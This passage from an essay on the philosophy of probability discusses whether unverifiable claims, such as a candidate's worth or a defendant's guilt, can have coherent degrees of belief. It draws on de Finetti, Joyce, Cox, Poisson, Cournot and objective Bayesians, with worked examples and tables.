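For any price p between 0 and 1, p − v is negative if H is true and positive if H is false. So whatever stakes the gambler chooses, the bookmaker cannot lose in both cases. More generally, de Finetti proved in 1931 that prices are coherent, meaning that no set of bets guarantees the bookmaker a loss, exactly when they obey the rules of probability.

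Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* argues that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure beliefs, not as a definition of them. De Finetti worried that the measurement could go wrong. For example, people may name prices that differ from what they believe if one side of the bet knows more than the other.

He also required the two sides to agree in advance on what would verify or disprove the claim, so that they could not argue about who had won. They can bet on "It will rain in Russell Square tomorrow" once they agree on who will look. To bet on "This candidate is worthy", they must first agree on a test, such as her supervisor's rating after two years, and then they are betting on the rating.

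### A ticket that never pays

Suppose a bookmaker has coherent prices for several claims that people will eventually decide, and then adds a claim that nobody can ever decide. Flaminio and colleagues proved that the prices remain coherent only if the new claim's price is 0.

The proof depends on gamblers paying before the result, as they do at a racecourse. If the price α is above 0, a gambler who bets a stake of S on the claim pays αS. No result ever comes, so the gambler gets nothing back and is certain to lose αS. Gamblers may choose either side of the bet, so they can also make the bookmaker pay αS and lose it. If the price is 0, nobody pays or receives anything, and the other bets are unaffected.

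The example of tomorrow's rain and the exact number of last winter's raindrops shows how the new theorem differs from ordinary probability. The two claims can be true or false in four combinations, and a person might give each combination a probability of 1/4, which makes each claim 1/2. These beliefs obey all the usual rules of probability. The new theorem allows a price of 1/2 for the claim about rain but requires a price of 0 for the claim about raindrops. One half is far too high for an exact number of raindrops anyway, but the theorem would also rule out any other positive price.

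The opposite claim, that some other number of drops fell, is also impossible to decide, so its price is 0 too. But "either that number fell or it did not" is certainly true, so its price is 1, while the prices of the two separate claims add up to 0. Flaminio and colleagues accept this and apply the addition rule only to claims that people have decided or will be able to decide. They define no number for claims that evidence could prove but never disprove, such as the claim that a computer program will stop.

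A committee would therefore have to price both "worthy" and "not worthy" at 0. Those prices are correct, since nobody should pay for a ticket that can never win. But a ticket's price depends both on how probable the claim is and on how likely someone is to prove it if it is true. Suppose the member thinks that a convict is innocent with probability 0.10. If he is innocent, the probability that someone will prove it is 0.20, and if he is guilty, the probability that someone will prove it beyond question is 0.02. A ticket that pays £1 on proof of innocence is worth 0.10 × 0.20, or 2p, and one that pays £1 on proof of guilt is worth 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8p. The prices are nearly equal, though she is 90 per cent sure that he is guilty. If proof became impossible, both prices would fall to 0, but her belief could stay at 0.90. The theorem shows that ticket prices do not measure belief in an uncheckable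 claim, but it gives no reason to think that the belief itself should be 0.

Berkovitz concludes instead that, in de Finetti's theory, an unverifiable event has no probability at all. If a bet is never settled, nobody loses by it, so prices of 0.70 and 0.50 do no more harm than 0.60 and 0.40. Coherence then no longer separates good sets of beliefs from bad ones. A person can still have some degree of expectation about the event, but Berkovitz holds that de Finetti would not have called it a probability. The two conclusions differ because the gambler in Flaminio and colleagues' game pays at the start and never gets the money back, while Berkovitz assumes that an unsettled bet costs nothing.

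De Finetti later replaced betting with a penalty based on the square of the difference between a person's stated belief and the truth. Flaminio and colleagues note that this does not help with uncheckable claims, because nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing the truth.

According to Berkovitz, de Finetti limited probability to verifiable events because he saw probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty, and beliefs about unverifiable events have no value as tools. De Finetti did not define "verifiable" exactly. He wrote that it had degrees and shades of meaning, and Berkovitz thinks he would have accepted some highly theoretical or idealised ways of verifying an event. A generous reading might therefore count a defendant's guilt as verifiable, since a camera in the right room would have recorded the crime. The claim that beliefs about unverifiable matters are useless is harder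 to accept, because courts and committees have to act on such beliefs.

### The box that nobody opens

D'Agostini ends his game with the six boxes in a way that tests the demand for verification. Suppose six draws from the chosen box give two white balls and four black ones. For a box with i white balls out of five, the probability of that sequence is (i/5)² × (1 − i/5)⁴. The boxes were equally probable at the start, so the posterior for each is proportional to this number. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every box gives i² × (5 − i)⁴:

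| White balls in the box | i² × (5 − i)⁴ | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 256 = 256 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 × 81 = 324 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 9 × 16 = 144 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 740 | 1.00 |

The players' degree of belief that the box has two white balls should be 324/740, or 44 per cent. They expect D'Agostini to open it, but he puts it back with the others and shuffles the boxes. He argues that they should keep their 44 per cent degree of belief even though nobody can now identify the box, and he asks how often judges and jurors learn for certain whether a defendant was guilty.

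A ticket paying £1 if the box held two white balls was worth 44p while someone could still open the box, and nothing after the shuffle. But the shuffle gave the players no information about what the box contained, so a player would have had no reason to lower her degree of belief from 0.44 to 0. This is a strong argument against equating the ticket's price with the degree of belief.

The game also shows how a belief about something unseen can be useful. Averaging the share of white balls over the boxes gives a probability of 0.38 that the next ball will be white, which the players can check by drawing again. If a player's beliefs in the six boxes added up to 1.2, her forecasts for white and black would too, and a gambler could make her lose money on the next draw. Bets on the balls can therefore penalise incoherent beliefs about the boxes. Similarly, a member's belief that a candidate is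 worthy affects how probable she should think a good rating is. Bets can't penalise incoherence in this way if the claim has no checkable consequences left, as with last winter's raindrops.

The game is easier than most real cases. The random choice of box provides the prior, and the numbers of balls provide the likelihoods. The players also know what they would see if they opened the box. An unsolved murder is similar in that last respect, because everyone understands what it would mean for the accused to have done it. By contrast, a committee using the word "worthy" first has to say what would count as finding out.

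### Imaginary bets and urns

People can also imagine that somebody settles the bet. Laplace did this when he reported Alexis Bouvard's calculation that the mass of Saturn was 1/3,512 of the sun's. He put the odds at 11,000 to 1 that the error was less than a hundredth of that value, which is a probability of 0.9999. D'Agostini points out that nobody could strictly have settled such a bet, so Laplace must have meant it as a way of expressing how sure he was. (Astronomers now put the fraction at about 1/3,498, so he would have won.)

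The committee member could likewise imagine that a sealed envelope contains the true answer about the candidate and will be opened tomorrow. She could then ask herself what she would pay for a ticket that returns £100 if the answer is "worthy". If she would pay £70 for that ticket and £50 for a matching one on "not worthy", she would lose £20 by buying both, whichever answer was in the envelope.

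An imaginary loss does no harm, but according to Ramsey the sure loss reveals that the person's choices are already inconsistent, because they depend on how the options are described. The member would pay £120 for the two tickets when they are offered separately, though together they are worth exactly £100. Ramsey's 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, dropped his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Berkovitz thinks this kind of reading misrepresents de Finetti because it would also apply to unverifiable events, but for a committee that wider application is an advantage.

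The imaginary bet has to be settled whichever answer is true. Suppose instead that both sides get their money back unless someone proves the convict innocent or guilty. The probability of proof is 0.020 + 0.018, or 0.038, and proof of innocence accounts for 0.020 of that. A fair price for a bet on innocence is therefore 0.020/0.038, or 0.53, although the member believes in his innocence only to degree 0.10. A real bet like this would measure how likely she thinks his innocence is if proof turns up. The envelope avoids the problem because its existence is no evidence for either answer. But there must still be an answer to put in it, so it does not help if nobody has decided what "worthy" means.

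Comparing a belief with a draw from an urn avoids money. D'Agostini gives the example of a phone that reports a boat's position as a circle, with a probability of 0.68 that the boat is inside. Someone who accepts this should be as confident that the boat is inside as they would be of drawing a white ball from a box with 68 white balls and 32 black ones. The member can find her own number by imagining an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them white, and asking whether she is more confident that the candidate is worthy or that she would draw a white ball. She then tries 60 white balls, and so on, until she is equally confident of both. If that happens at 45 white balls, her degree of belief is 0.45. She should then be as confident that the candidate is not worthy as she is of drawing one of the other 55 balls, so her two degrees of belief add up to 1.

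Berkovitz notes that in 1937 de Finetti began from judgments that one event is more probable than another, and saw it as an advantage that they left out money. A committee must not offer a prize for the same reason. Nobody could ever award one for the candidate's being worthy, so a member who wanted the prize should choose the urn even if it held a single white ball. She has to make the comparison honestly with nothing to gain, and she may find that any number of white balls from 40 to 55 seems about right.

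### Accuracy without discovery

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that the betting argument shows only that incoherent beliefs are imprudent. He wanted a reason that concerned how well beliefs represent the world. On his view, a belief in something true is more accurate the stronger it is, and a belief in something false is more accurate the weaker it is. One way to measure inaccuracy is to take the difference between each belief and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and add up the squares:

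| Belief in H and in not-H | Squared error if H is true | Squared error if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The second pair of beliefs is closer to the truth whether or not the candidate is worthy, so the member can know that it is more accurate than 0.7 and 0.5 without ever learning which is the case.

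A graph shows why this always works, with belief in H on one axis and belief in not-H on the other. The point (1, 0) represents H being true, (0, 1) represents H being false, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The shortest route from (0.7, 0.5) to that line meets it at a right angle at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, this move reduces the squared distance to both ends of the line by the square of its own length, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. No move from a point already on the line gets closer to both ends, because getting closer to one means getting further from the other.

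De Finetti had proved this result for a game with money penalties. In Joyce's illustration, someone who reports 0.6 and 0.2 pays a cent more than someone who reports 0.7 and 0.3, whatever the truth is. Joyce kept the mathematics but treated accuracy as the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes the general form of such arguments, in which a set of beliefs is irrational if some alternative would be better however the world turns out.

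The argument works only if exactly one of H and not-H is true. If "worthy" has no definite meaning, perhaps neither is true, which adds the point (0, 0) to the map. A member who believed each to degree 0.3 would then have a squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.50 for one who believed each to degree 0.5. Incoherent beliefs that add up to less than 1 might therefore be more accurate than coherent ones.

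How error is measured also matters. If the member adds up the plain differences instead of their squares, 0.7 and 0.5 have an error of 0.8 if H is true and 1.2 if it is false, the same as 0.6 and 0.4. No coherent pair does better in both cases. A good reason not to use plain differences is that someone who believed a claim to degree 0.6 would then expect a smaller error from moving to complete certainty, which is a strange result for a measure of accuracy. Joyce defended conditions that any reasonable measure should meet, but according to Berkovitz he later conceded that he had not justified all of them well.

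Berkovitz's deeper objection is that Joyce's notion of accuracy plays no real part in deciding what anyone should believe. Suppose somebody knows that a coin has a probability of 0.3 of landing heads, and believes in heads to degree 0.3. That seems to be the best possible belief, but if the coin lands heads, a belief of 0.9 will count as more accurate. The example shows that a reasonable belief can turn out less accurate than an unreasonable one. But the argument against 0.7 and 0.5 does not depend on how things turn out, because those beliefs do worse either way.

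### An argument from consistent reasoning

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox published an argument that uses neither bets nor errors. He supposed that a person gives each claim a number for how plausible it is, and asked which rules for combining the numbers are consistent. He assumed that the plausibility of not-H depends only on the plausibility of H, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true.

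Call the second rule F. A person can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining A with B first or B with C first, and the answers must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Suppose the three numbers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.55, but starting with the last two gives 0.65, so averaging is inconsistent. Multiplication gives 0.192 both times. Cox showed that any smooth rule that passes this test amounts to multiplication once the numbers are rescaled. His assumption about not-H then means that the rescaled numbers for H and not-H add up to 1. Odds, for example, follow different rules of arithmetic from probabilities, but anyone can convert one into the other, so a committee that used odds consistently would be using probabilities in another form.

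Giving "A and B" the smaller of the numbers for A and B, as the best-known logic of degrees of truth does, also passes the test. Cox's smoothness requirement, which may look like a technicality, excludes this rule, but there is a better reason to reject it for degrees of belief. If A becomes much more plausible while B stays at 0.4, "A and B" should usually become more plausible too, and under this rule it might not.

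The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that Cox's proof can fail if there are only finitely many claims. Adding claims about draws from imaginary urns avoids this problem, because they supply as many levels of plausibility as needed. Cox's assumption that a single number can represent how plausible a claim is remains more controversial. He also relied on ordinary logic, in which H and not-H are never both true and "not not-H" means the same as H, so he too needed a definite claim. When a claim is definite but its truth is hidden, his argument and Joyce's give good reasons to keep beliefs about it coherent, even with no prospect of checking them.

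### From belief to decision

All these arguments would accept 0.85 for "worthy" and 0.15 for "not worthy" as readily as 0.45 and 0.55. The difference matters when the committee has to act. Let G be the gain from appointing a worthy candidate and L the loss from appointing an unworthy one, both compared with leaving the post empty. If the degree of belief is p, the expected result of an appointment is

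p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive if p is greater than L/(L + G), so the committee should appoint the candidate only if its belief exceeds that threshold.

| Loss if unworthy (L) | Gain if worthy (G) | Appoint if belief exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 |

If the degree of belief that a candidate is worthy is 0.45, the candidate should get the post if an unworthy appointee would do half as much harm as a worthy one would do good, but not if the harm and the good would be equal. Courts can use the same formula. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good, the threshold for conviction is 0.90. Poisson's probability of guilt after a 7 to 5 vote, 0.94, meets that threshold, but Laplace's, 0.71, does not.

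If the committee could appoint someone else instead, it should compare the candidate with that person, not with an empty post. If appointing the other person has expected value V, the threshold rises to (L + V)/(L + G). With L = 3, G = 2 and V = 0.5, it rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

The gains and losses from a decision do not depend on anyone discovering the truth. An innocent person in prison suffers even if everyone is sure of his guilt, and a department with an unworthy head may do badly for years without anyone knowing why. A bet, by contrast, pays only when somebody establishes the result. The best reason to think beliefs about unverifiable events are useful is that a committee with no degree of belief in the candidate's worth would have nothing to compare with the threshold.

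The formula assumes that people should go by the average result, a rule Condorcet defended by considering many similar cases. Suppose a committee appoints 100 candidates, each with a probability of 0.60 of being worthy, when L is 3 and G is 2. It can expect about 60 worthy appointees, who bring a gain of 120, and about 40 unworthy ones, who bring a loss of 120, so it breaks even, as the threshold implies. Condorcet thought that people who are forced into an agreement should follow the average, because that rule is most likely to keep the total injustice small over many cases. People who are free to refuse may want more protection if the stakes are high. Unlike a court, which must give a verdict, a committee can often leave a post empty for a year.

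We can also infer a range for a member's degree of belief from her decisions. If she would appoint the candidate when L and G are equal but not when L is twice G, her degree of belief must lie between 0.50 and 0.67. This works only if she has stated her L and G. Otherwise, a vote against the candidate might come from a belief of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.50, or from a belief of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.70.

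A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. D'Agostini shows his audiences another box, which they may open, containing five white balls and five black ones. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 from this box and also 1/2 from the unknown box at the start of the game. Many people still prefer to bet on the box they can open, even when he moves the prize from white to black. If they had first chosen it because they thought white was less probable in the unknown box, they should prefer the unknown box once the prize is on black.

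For a single bet with no chance to learn more, the boxes are equally good. But if players may draw one ball and put it back before they choose a colour, the unknown box is better. Drawing a white ball from it raises the probability that the next one will be white from 0.50 to 0.73, and a black ball does the same for black, while a draw from the open box changes nothing. Two candidates can differ in the same way. If the committee believes in both to degree 0.45 and its threshold is 0.50, it should reject both on the present evidence. But the first may have little in her file, while the second has three references and a long employment record that give conflicting evidence. A structured interview with a likelihood ratio of 1.76 would raise the committee's degree of belief in the first candidate to 0.59, enough to appoint her. It would probably change the committee's belief in the second less,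 because the file would already contain much of what the interview revealed.

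## The objection that this is not an objective probability

Suppose the committee member reports her 0.45 and a colleague replies that it is not an objective probability. An objective probability is a feature of the world, not of the person judging it, such as the frequency of heads in a long series of tosses. The colleague may mean several things, some of which are true: that a single candidate has no frequency, that nobody can calculate with human judgements, that 0.45 is a different kind of probability from the ones mathematicians study, or that it is arbitrary because it depends on the judge.

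### A single candidate has no frequency

A strict frequentist rejects the 0.45 because the candidate either is worthy or is not. D'Agostini notes that strict frequentists say the same about his closed box, which either contains two white balls or does not. *Testing the Multiverse* (Barnes, 2017), a paper on how cosmologists can test their theories, quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1921 that "we can know nothing of the probability of hypotheses". Venn and von Mises held that only a series or a group has a probability. Venn thought the credibility of witnesses was among the worst examples that writers on probability could choose.

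A committee might try to borrow a frequency from a group the candidate belongs to. It cannot count worthy people, but it can count people whose supervisors rated them well. Suppose it has records of 200 past appointees, and the candidate has a doctorate and has changed jobs often:

| Group | Appointees | Rated well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| People with doctorates | 80 | 56 | 0.70 |
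| People who changed jobs often | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |
| People with doctorates who changed jobs often | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

She belongs to all four groups, and the records don't show which group's share applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The usual advice is to take the narrowest group with reliable figures, but neither the group with doctorates nor the group of frequent job-changers contains the other, and four people are too few to give a reliable figure. If the committee keeps narrowing the group until it matches her in every respect, she will be its only member and the share will be 0 or 1, as the frequentist said at the beginning.

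A Bayesian has to use all the facts together. If having a doctorate and changing jobs often are independent both among well-rated people and among the rest, the committee can multiply their likelihood ratios. The starting odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.56 for the doctorate and 0.44 for the job changes gives odds of 1.04, or a probability of 0.51. The committee also knows that three of the four people most like her did well. If it gives its 0.51 as much weight as a record of 20 such people, the combined estimate is (20 × 0.51 + 3)/24, or 0.55. This is a sensible way to use the records, but the assumption of independence and the figure of 20 are both judgements.

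The reference class problem therefore remains even if probabilities are not defined as frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects most other interpretations. Doctors face it when they give a patient a prognosis, and one proposal is that they should treat such probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that this does not solve the problem, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should count.

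When an outcome can be checked, a large number of cases can help settle disagreements about it. If one committee member relies on doctorates and another on job changes, they will disagree most about people who have both, and the ratings of enough such people would show whose forecasts were closer. No similar record can settle a disagreement about worth itself.

The frequentist is right that 0.45 is not a frequency and that no frequency determines it. But scientists need probabilities for things that happen only once. Barnes discusses a graph, based on data from the Planck satellite, that gives a probability of about 95 per cent that the average density of matter in the universe is between 0.27 and 0.36 of a critical value. That probability describes how strongly the data support the range. It cannot be a share of universes, because there is only one universe and it has one average density.

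### Poinsot's protest at the Academy

In 1836 the Paris Academy of Sciences debated whether mathematicians could apply their calculations to human decisions. Poisson, in *Note sur la loi des grands nombres*, told its members that frequencies become stable in large numbers of cases even when the probability varies from case to case. He imagined tossing 2,000 different five-franc coins once each and getting one face 1,200 times and the other 800 times. Even if the coins all have slightly different biases, another large batch from the same mint should give the two faces in about the same ratio. He thought trials were similar, because French juries had acquitted between 38 and 40 per cent of the accused every year for six years.

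The mathematician Louis Poinsot called this a false application of mathematics. Laplace himself had admitted that two people could get different results from the same data, so Poinsot thought they would next have to calculate the probability that the calculation was wrong. Charles Dupin objected that averages hide the differences that matter. The revolutionary tribunal had acquitted barely 5 per cent of the accused, and acquittal rates also differed between regions, so the average for all France did not describe any one of them. In Poisson's later figures, even a single defendant belonged to groups with different acquittal rates. For a woman tried for theft in Paris around 1830, these were 0.43 for women, 0.34 for crimes against property and 0.35 for Paris.

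The engineer Claude-Louis Navier defended Poisson. He said the calculation only gave the probability of each event, and that critics wrongly supposed it was meant to predict which event would happen.

The argument continued at the next session, where Poisson defended the calculation in *Note sur le calcul des probabilités* and returned to the jury figures. In 1831 the law began to require eight votes to convict instead of seven, and the conviction rate fell by almost exactly the share of the accused whom juries had previously convicted by 7 to 5.

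Poinsot accepted calculating probabilities for lotteries and insurance, where people can list the possible cases. But he objected to expressing a witness's truthfulness as a number, as if people were dice with some faces for truth and others for error. He considered the use of such numbers in a criminal case "a kind of aberration of the mind".

Poisson answered that a critic should point to the mistake in his calculation or show that it disagreed with observation. He added that common sense can fail even with a coin. If a coin may be biased and nobody knows which way, each face is equally probable on the first toss, but two tosses are more likely to match than to differ. If either face has a probability of 0.6, the probability of a match is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52.

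Poisson was partly right. Human decisions do have stable frequencies, and the conviction rate in 1831 fell as the earlier verdicts implied. But that agreement concerned only how often juries convict, and did not test any claim about how often they are right. In his own figures from Belgium, courts of five judges had acquitted about 18 per cent of the accused, and the rate rose to about 40 per cent when juries replaced them in 1831. The share of guilty people among the accused is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, so an acquittal rate can be steady and still depend mostly on who is judging.

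He also argued that results nobody can verify deserve the same confidence as verified ones if they come from the same principles. Astronomers had recently correctly predicted the return of Halley's comet, so people could trust a forecast of its next return, around 1910, though nobody in the room expected to see it. This comparison overstates the support for his work on juries, because nobody had checked his method on defendants whose guilt was later established, as astronomers had checked theirs on an earlier return of the comet.

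### What Poisson conceded

In his book of the following year, Poisson wrote that finding the chance of error in an isolated verdict requires "precarious presumptions", which can lead to almost any result one wants. He had in mind Laplace's assumption that a juror's accuracy is equally likely to be any value from 1/2 to 1, and objected that infinitely many other assumptions also make jurors right more often than wrong.

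Suppose instead that the probability density rises in a straight line, from zero at an accuracy of 1/2 to its highest value at an accuracy of 1. This seems at least as reasonable as Laplace's assumption, but it lowers the probability that the same 7 to 5 conviction is wrong from 0.29 to 0.20.

Poisson thought that the chance of error over a year's trials mattered more to society and the accused than any particular verdict did. A court trying one defendant cannot take that view. Poisson's 0.94 for a 7 to 5 conviction describes a verdict picked at random from thousands, just as 12 to 8 describes the mint's coins. A juror who has heard the evidence knows much more about this case and should not simply adopt the average, just as someone who has examined a bent coin should not simply bet on it at 12 to 8. To get from the average to the case, the juror has to make assumptions of the kind Poisson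 called precarious.

Poisson compared the problem to marine insurance. The share of ships lost on long voyages is nearly constant, so a company that insures many ships can be almost certain of a profit, while one that insures few is betting. But an insurer with only one ship still has to set a premium, just as a committee with only one post to fill still has to make a decision.

### Mill's average and Poincaré's sheep

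John Stuart Mill also attacked the calculations about juries and witnesses, calling such work "the real opprobrium of mathematics". He thought an average over many people or trials was of very little use for judging one that differed greatly from it. In his *System of Logic*, Mill explains that even if nine out of ten A are known to be B, nobody can count on that rate for a special kind of A that the average did not cover. He preferred to judge a witness by his consistency, conduct under questioning and interest in the case.

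This objection does not depend on a frequentist theory of probability. Skyrms (2018), in *Mill's Conversion*, describes how Mill held a frequency view in the first edition of 1843, basing probability on the known proportion of cases in which a fact occurs. In the second edition, Mill instead regarded an event's probability as the strength of someone's grounds for expecting it, but he kept his criticism of the jury calculations. A modern Bayesian can agree with most of that criticism, because a witness's consistency and interest in the case are evidence with their own likelihoods, and using them is better than relying on an average.

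The French mathematician Henri Poincaré attacked the assumption that jurors decide independently. Oscar Sheynin, the translator of Poisson's book, reports Poincaré's remark that people behave like the sheep of Panurge. In Rabelais's story, Panurge throws one sheep into the sea and the flock jumps after it. If each of 12 jurors is right with probability 0.75, a unanimous vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 3¹², or 531,441, when they vote independently, but by only 3 when 11 of them copy the first.

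Poincaré's remark is a serious criticism of Poisson's model, but it does not show that human judgement is beyond calculation. The 3 also comes from a calculation. To support his broader claim, Poinsot needed to explain why a person who can say that one witness is more believable than another must not say roughly how much more, and he did not.

### Cournot's other kinds of probability

The mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843), thought that people used one word for several different things. He distinguished these meanings:

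- **Objective mathematical probability** measures how easily an event can happen. It equals the proportion of chances that favour the event, and frequencies approach it as trials are repeated. It does not depend on what anyone knows.
- **Subjective mathematical probability** comes from counting cases as equal because one has no reason to favour any of them. It can vary from person to person. Cournot thought it could set the terms of a bet but did not describe a real relation between things.
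- **Philosophical probability** comes from a sense of order and simplicity in the world. Cournot held that nobody can express it as a number.

Suppose four measurements between 1 and 10,000 turn out to be 3, 30, 300 and 3,000. An observer will suspect a law because each number is ten times the one before. But some formula fits any four numbers, so the suspicion depends on how simple this formula is. Cournot saw no way to rank all possible formulas by simplicity, and thought that even such a ranking would not give a probability.

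Another example he gave was whether there is life on other planets. How believable people find this depends on how strongly those planets' resemblance to the Earth impresses them, and he did not expect science ever to settle the question. "This candidate is worthy" seems to be a proposition of the same kind. He thought opinions on such questions still had value, since nearly everything people know beyond strict logical proof rests on opinions like these.

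For trials, Cournot tried to avoid the problem by changing the question. Courts have no general test of whether a verdict is true, so he called a defendant "convictable" if a juror chosen at random would vote to convict with a probability above 1/2. A very large jury would then convict such a defendant by a majority. Poisson had used the word differently, basing it on public safety. Cournot estimated that juries convicted at most about one defendant in a thousand who was not convictable in his sense. He admitted that almost every juror might vote to convict an innocent person, and that no one could ever discover this from judicial statistics.

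The colleague who borrows Cournot's division is right that 0.45 is not an objective mathematical probability, but that does not rule out using a number, as Cournot's own example shows. Two people do the same calculation, and each makes a mistake one time in 20, so the probability that both are wrong is 1/400. He pointed out that if they get the same answer, the probability that they are wrong is much lower than 1/400, because two separate mistakes would seldom agree. But if both used a faulty table, it could be higher. He called the exact probability a complicated problem.

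Bayes' theorem can deal with it once someone supplies the missing assumptions. Suppose there are 100 equally probable wrong answers. The two people are both right with probability 0.95², or 0.9025, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.05²/100, or 0.000025. If they agree, the probability that they are wrong is about 1 in 36,000. If the table they share also has a 1 in 200 chance of an error that would give both the same wrong result, that probability rises to about 1 in 200. Similarly, Barnes suggests scientists can allow for simplicity by giving simpler theories higher priors.

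Cournot assumed that a numerical probability must come from counting chances or from a long series of trials. Ramsey and de Finetti later obtained numbers from bets, and the comparison with an urn gives numbers without using money. These methods measure an opinion but do not make it an objective probability. Cournot's warning is most useful when a committee treats 0.45 as if it came from counting chances or trials.

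### Does depending on the judge make a number arbitrary?

De Finetti answered the charge of subjectivity by saying that "probability does not exist", meaning that it does not exist in things. On his view, even the 1/2 for a coin is somebody's opinion about the coin. If he was right, the colleague's objection applies to every probability, not just to 0.45. But many physicists would say that a radium atom has a real tendency to decay, and D'Agostini allows that propensities might exist. He still agrees with de Finetti about degrees of belief, and his game with the boxes shows why.

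After one white draw, the players raise their probability for the box with five white balls from 1/6 to 1/3, although nothing inside the box has changed. Someone who did not see the draw will still say 1/6, and is not mistaken either. D'Agostini complains that many people confuse "subjective" with "arbitrary". The probability depends on what a person knows, but a player who saw the white ball is not free to answer 1/6.

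This answers the objection when people differ only in their information. In the game, the set-up fixes the priors and the likelihoods, so everyone who has seen the same draws should agree. But two committee members can read the same file and still assign different probabilities, because their probabilities also depend on judgement, including their priors and their opinions about referees.

Even so, a judgement can be good or bad. *The subjective theory* describes how de Finetti asked his students to give betting rates for Italian football matches and let the porter join in, who nearly always did best because he knew the most about football. His probabilities were as personal as the students' but not arbitrary. A committee that wants good judgements of worth should likewise ask people who know the work. These people will be harder to identify, because there are no published results to check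 their judgements against.

The personal theory allows some numbers that look arbitrary. A member who begins with a prior of 0.99 for every candidate with red hair can be coherent. If she has no evidence that hair colour matters, most people would call her prior unreasonable, but it need not violate the rules of probability.

### Can evidence fix the right number?

Objective Bayesians want rules that would exclude such a prior. Keynes, who treated probability as a logical relation, thought that the right degree of belief was the same for every rational person with the same evidence, though some people are better at seeing it than others. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined a reasoning robot. According to Barnes, the robot takes one proposition as given and produces a number for how certain a second proposition is. One of its rules is that identical states of knowledge must lead to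 identical probabilities.

The philosopher Jon Williamson asks for three things. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, they should fit what the evidence shows about frequencies or chances, and otherwise they should be as even as possible between the basic possibilities. Suppose reliable evidence shows only that between 60 and 80 per cent of people like the candidate do well. Her probability of doing well should then be 0.60, because this is the permitted value closest to 1/2. Followers of Jaynes measure evenness by entropy, which for two possibilities is

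−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is greatest at p = 1/2 and falls steadily on either side.

When there is no evidence to separate the possibilities, both approaches use a version of the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability. This works well for a die, whose shape provides a natural list of six. "Worthy" has no such list. Someone may divide the possibilities into worthy and not worthy, or divide the unworthy into those who fall just short and those who fall far short, or separate outstanding candidates from adequate ones. The earlier file, with its work sample, reference and missed deadline, had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.92. Keeping that ratio fixed gives these results:

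| Possibilities treated as equal | Prior for "worthy" | Belief after reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy; not worthy | 1/2 | 0.66 |
| Worthy; just short; far short | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Outstanding; adequate; not worthy | 2/3 | 0.79 |

If the threshold is 0.50, the committee rejects the candidate under the second list and appoints her under the other two, although it has the same information about her in all three cases.

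The problem also arises with a numerical scale. Suppose a candidate would take between one and three hours to do a standard task, and counts as worthy if they take no more than two. If every time is equally probable, the probability that the candidate is worthy is 1/2. Expressed as speed, the same range is 1/3 to 1 task per hour, with a cutoff of 1/2. If every speed is equally probable, the probability is (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/3), or 0.75. Time and speed describe the same performance, and someone who knows only the range has no reason to prefer one to the other.

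Barnes defends indifference by pointing out that not knowing which of two statements is true is very different from not knowing which of a trillion is true, and that probabilities should reflect this. He is right if the statements are given in advance. But he concedes that some questions may be too vague to have an answer. For example, it seems absurd to him that there is a single correct probability that the toilet paper is purple given that the plate is orange. Ramsey had made a similar complaint about Keynes. If people could perceive logical relations of probability, they should find it easiest with simple pairs such as "this is red" and "that is blue", yet nobody claims to know the probability of one given the other.

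Objective Bayesianism is therefore most convincing when symmetry or good records largely determine the probability. It gives a useful reason to reject the prior of 0.99 for red hair. But it does not supply one correct number for a claim like "this candidate is worthy", because somebody must first choose how to divide up the possibilities.

### Lewis's rule about known chances

Even people who reject indifference usually accept that a known chance should fix a degree of belief. If someone knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has no other evidence about how the toss will end, their degree of belief in heads should be 0.7. The philosopher David Lewis called this the Principal Principle. D'Agostini had thought it too obvious to need a name. When the chance itself is uncertain, he takes the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the coin's chance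 of heads is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.4, the degree of belief in heads should be 0.55.

The rule would connect the committee's number to something objective if worth had a known chance. But on Lewis's view, once a matter is settled, its chance is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The accused already did it or did not, and if worth means an ability the candidate now has, she already has it or lacks it. The member does not know which, so she must take the average:

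1 × P(worthy) + 0 × P(not worthy) = P(worthy)

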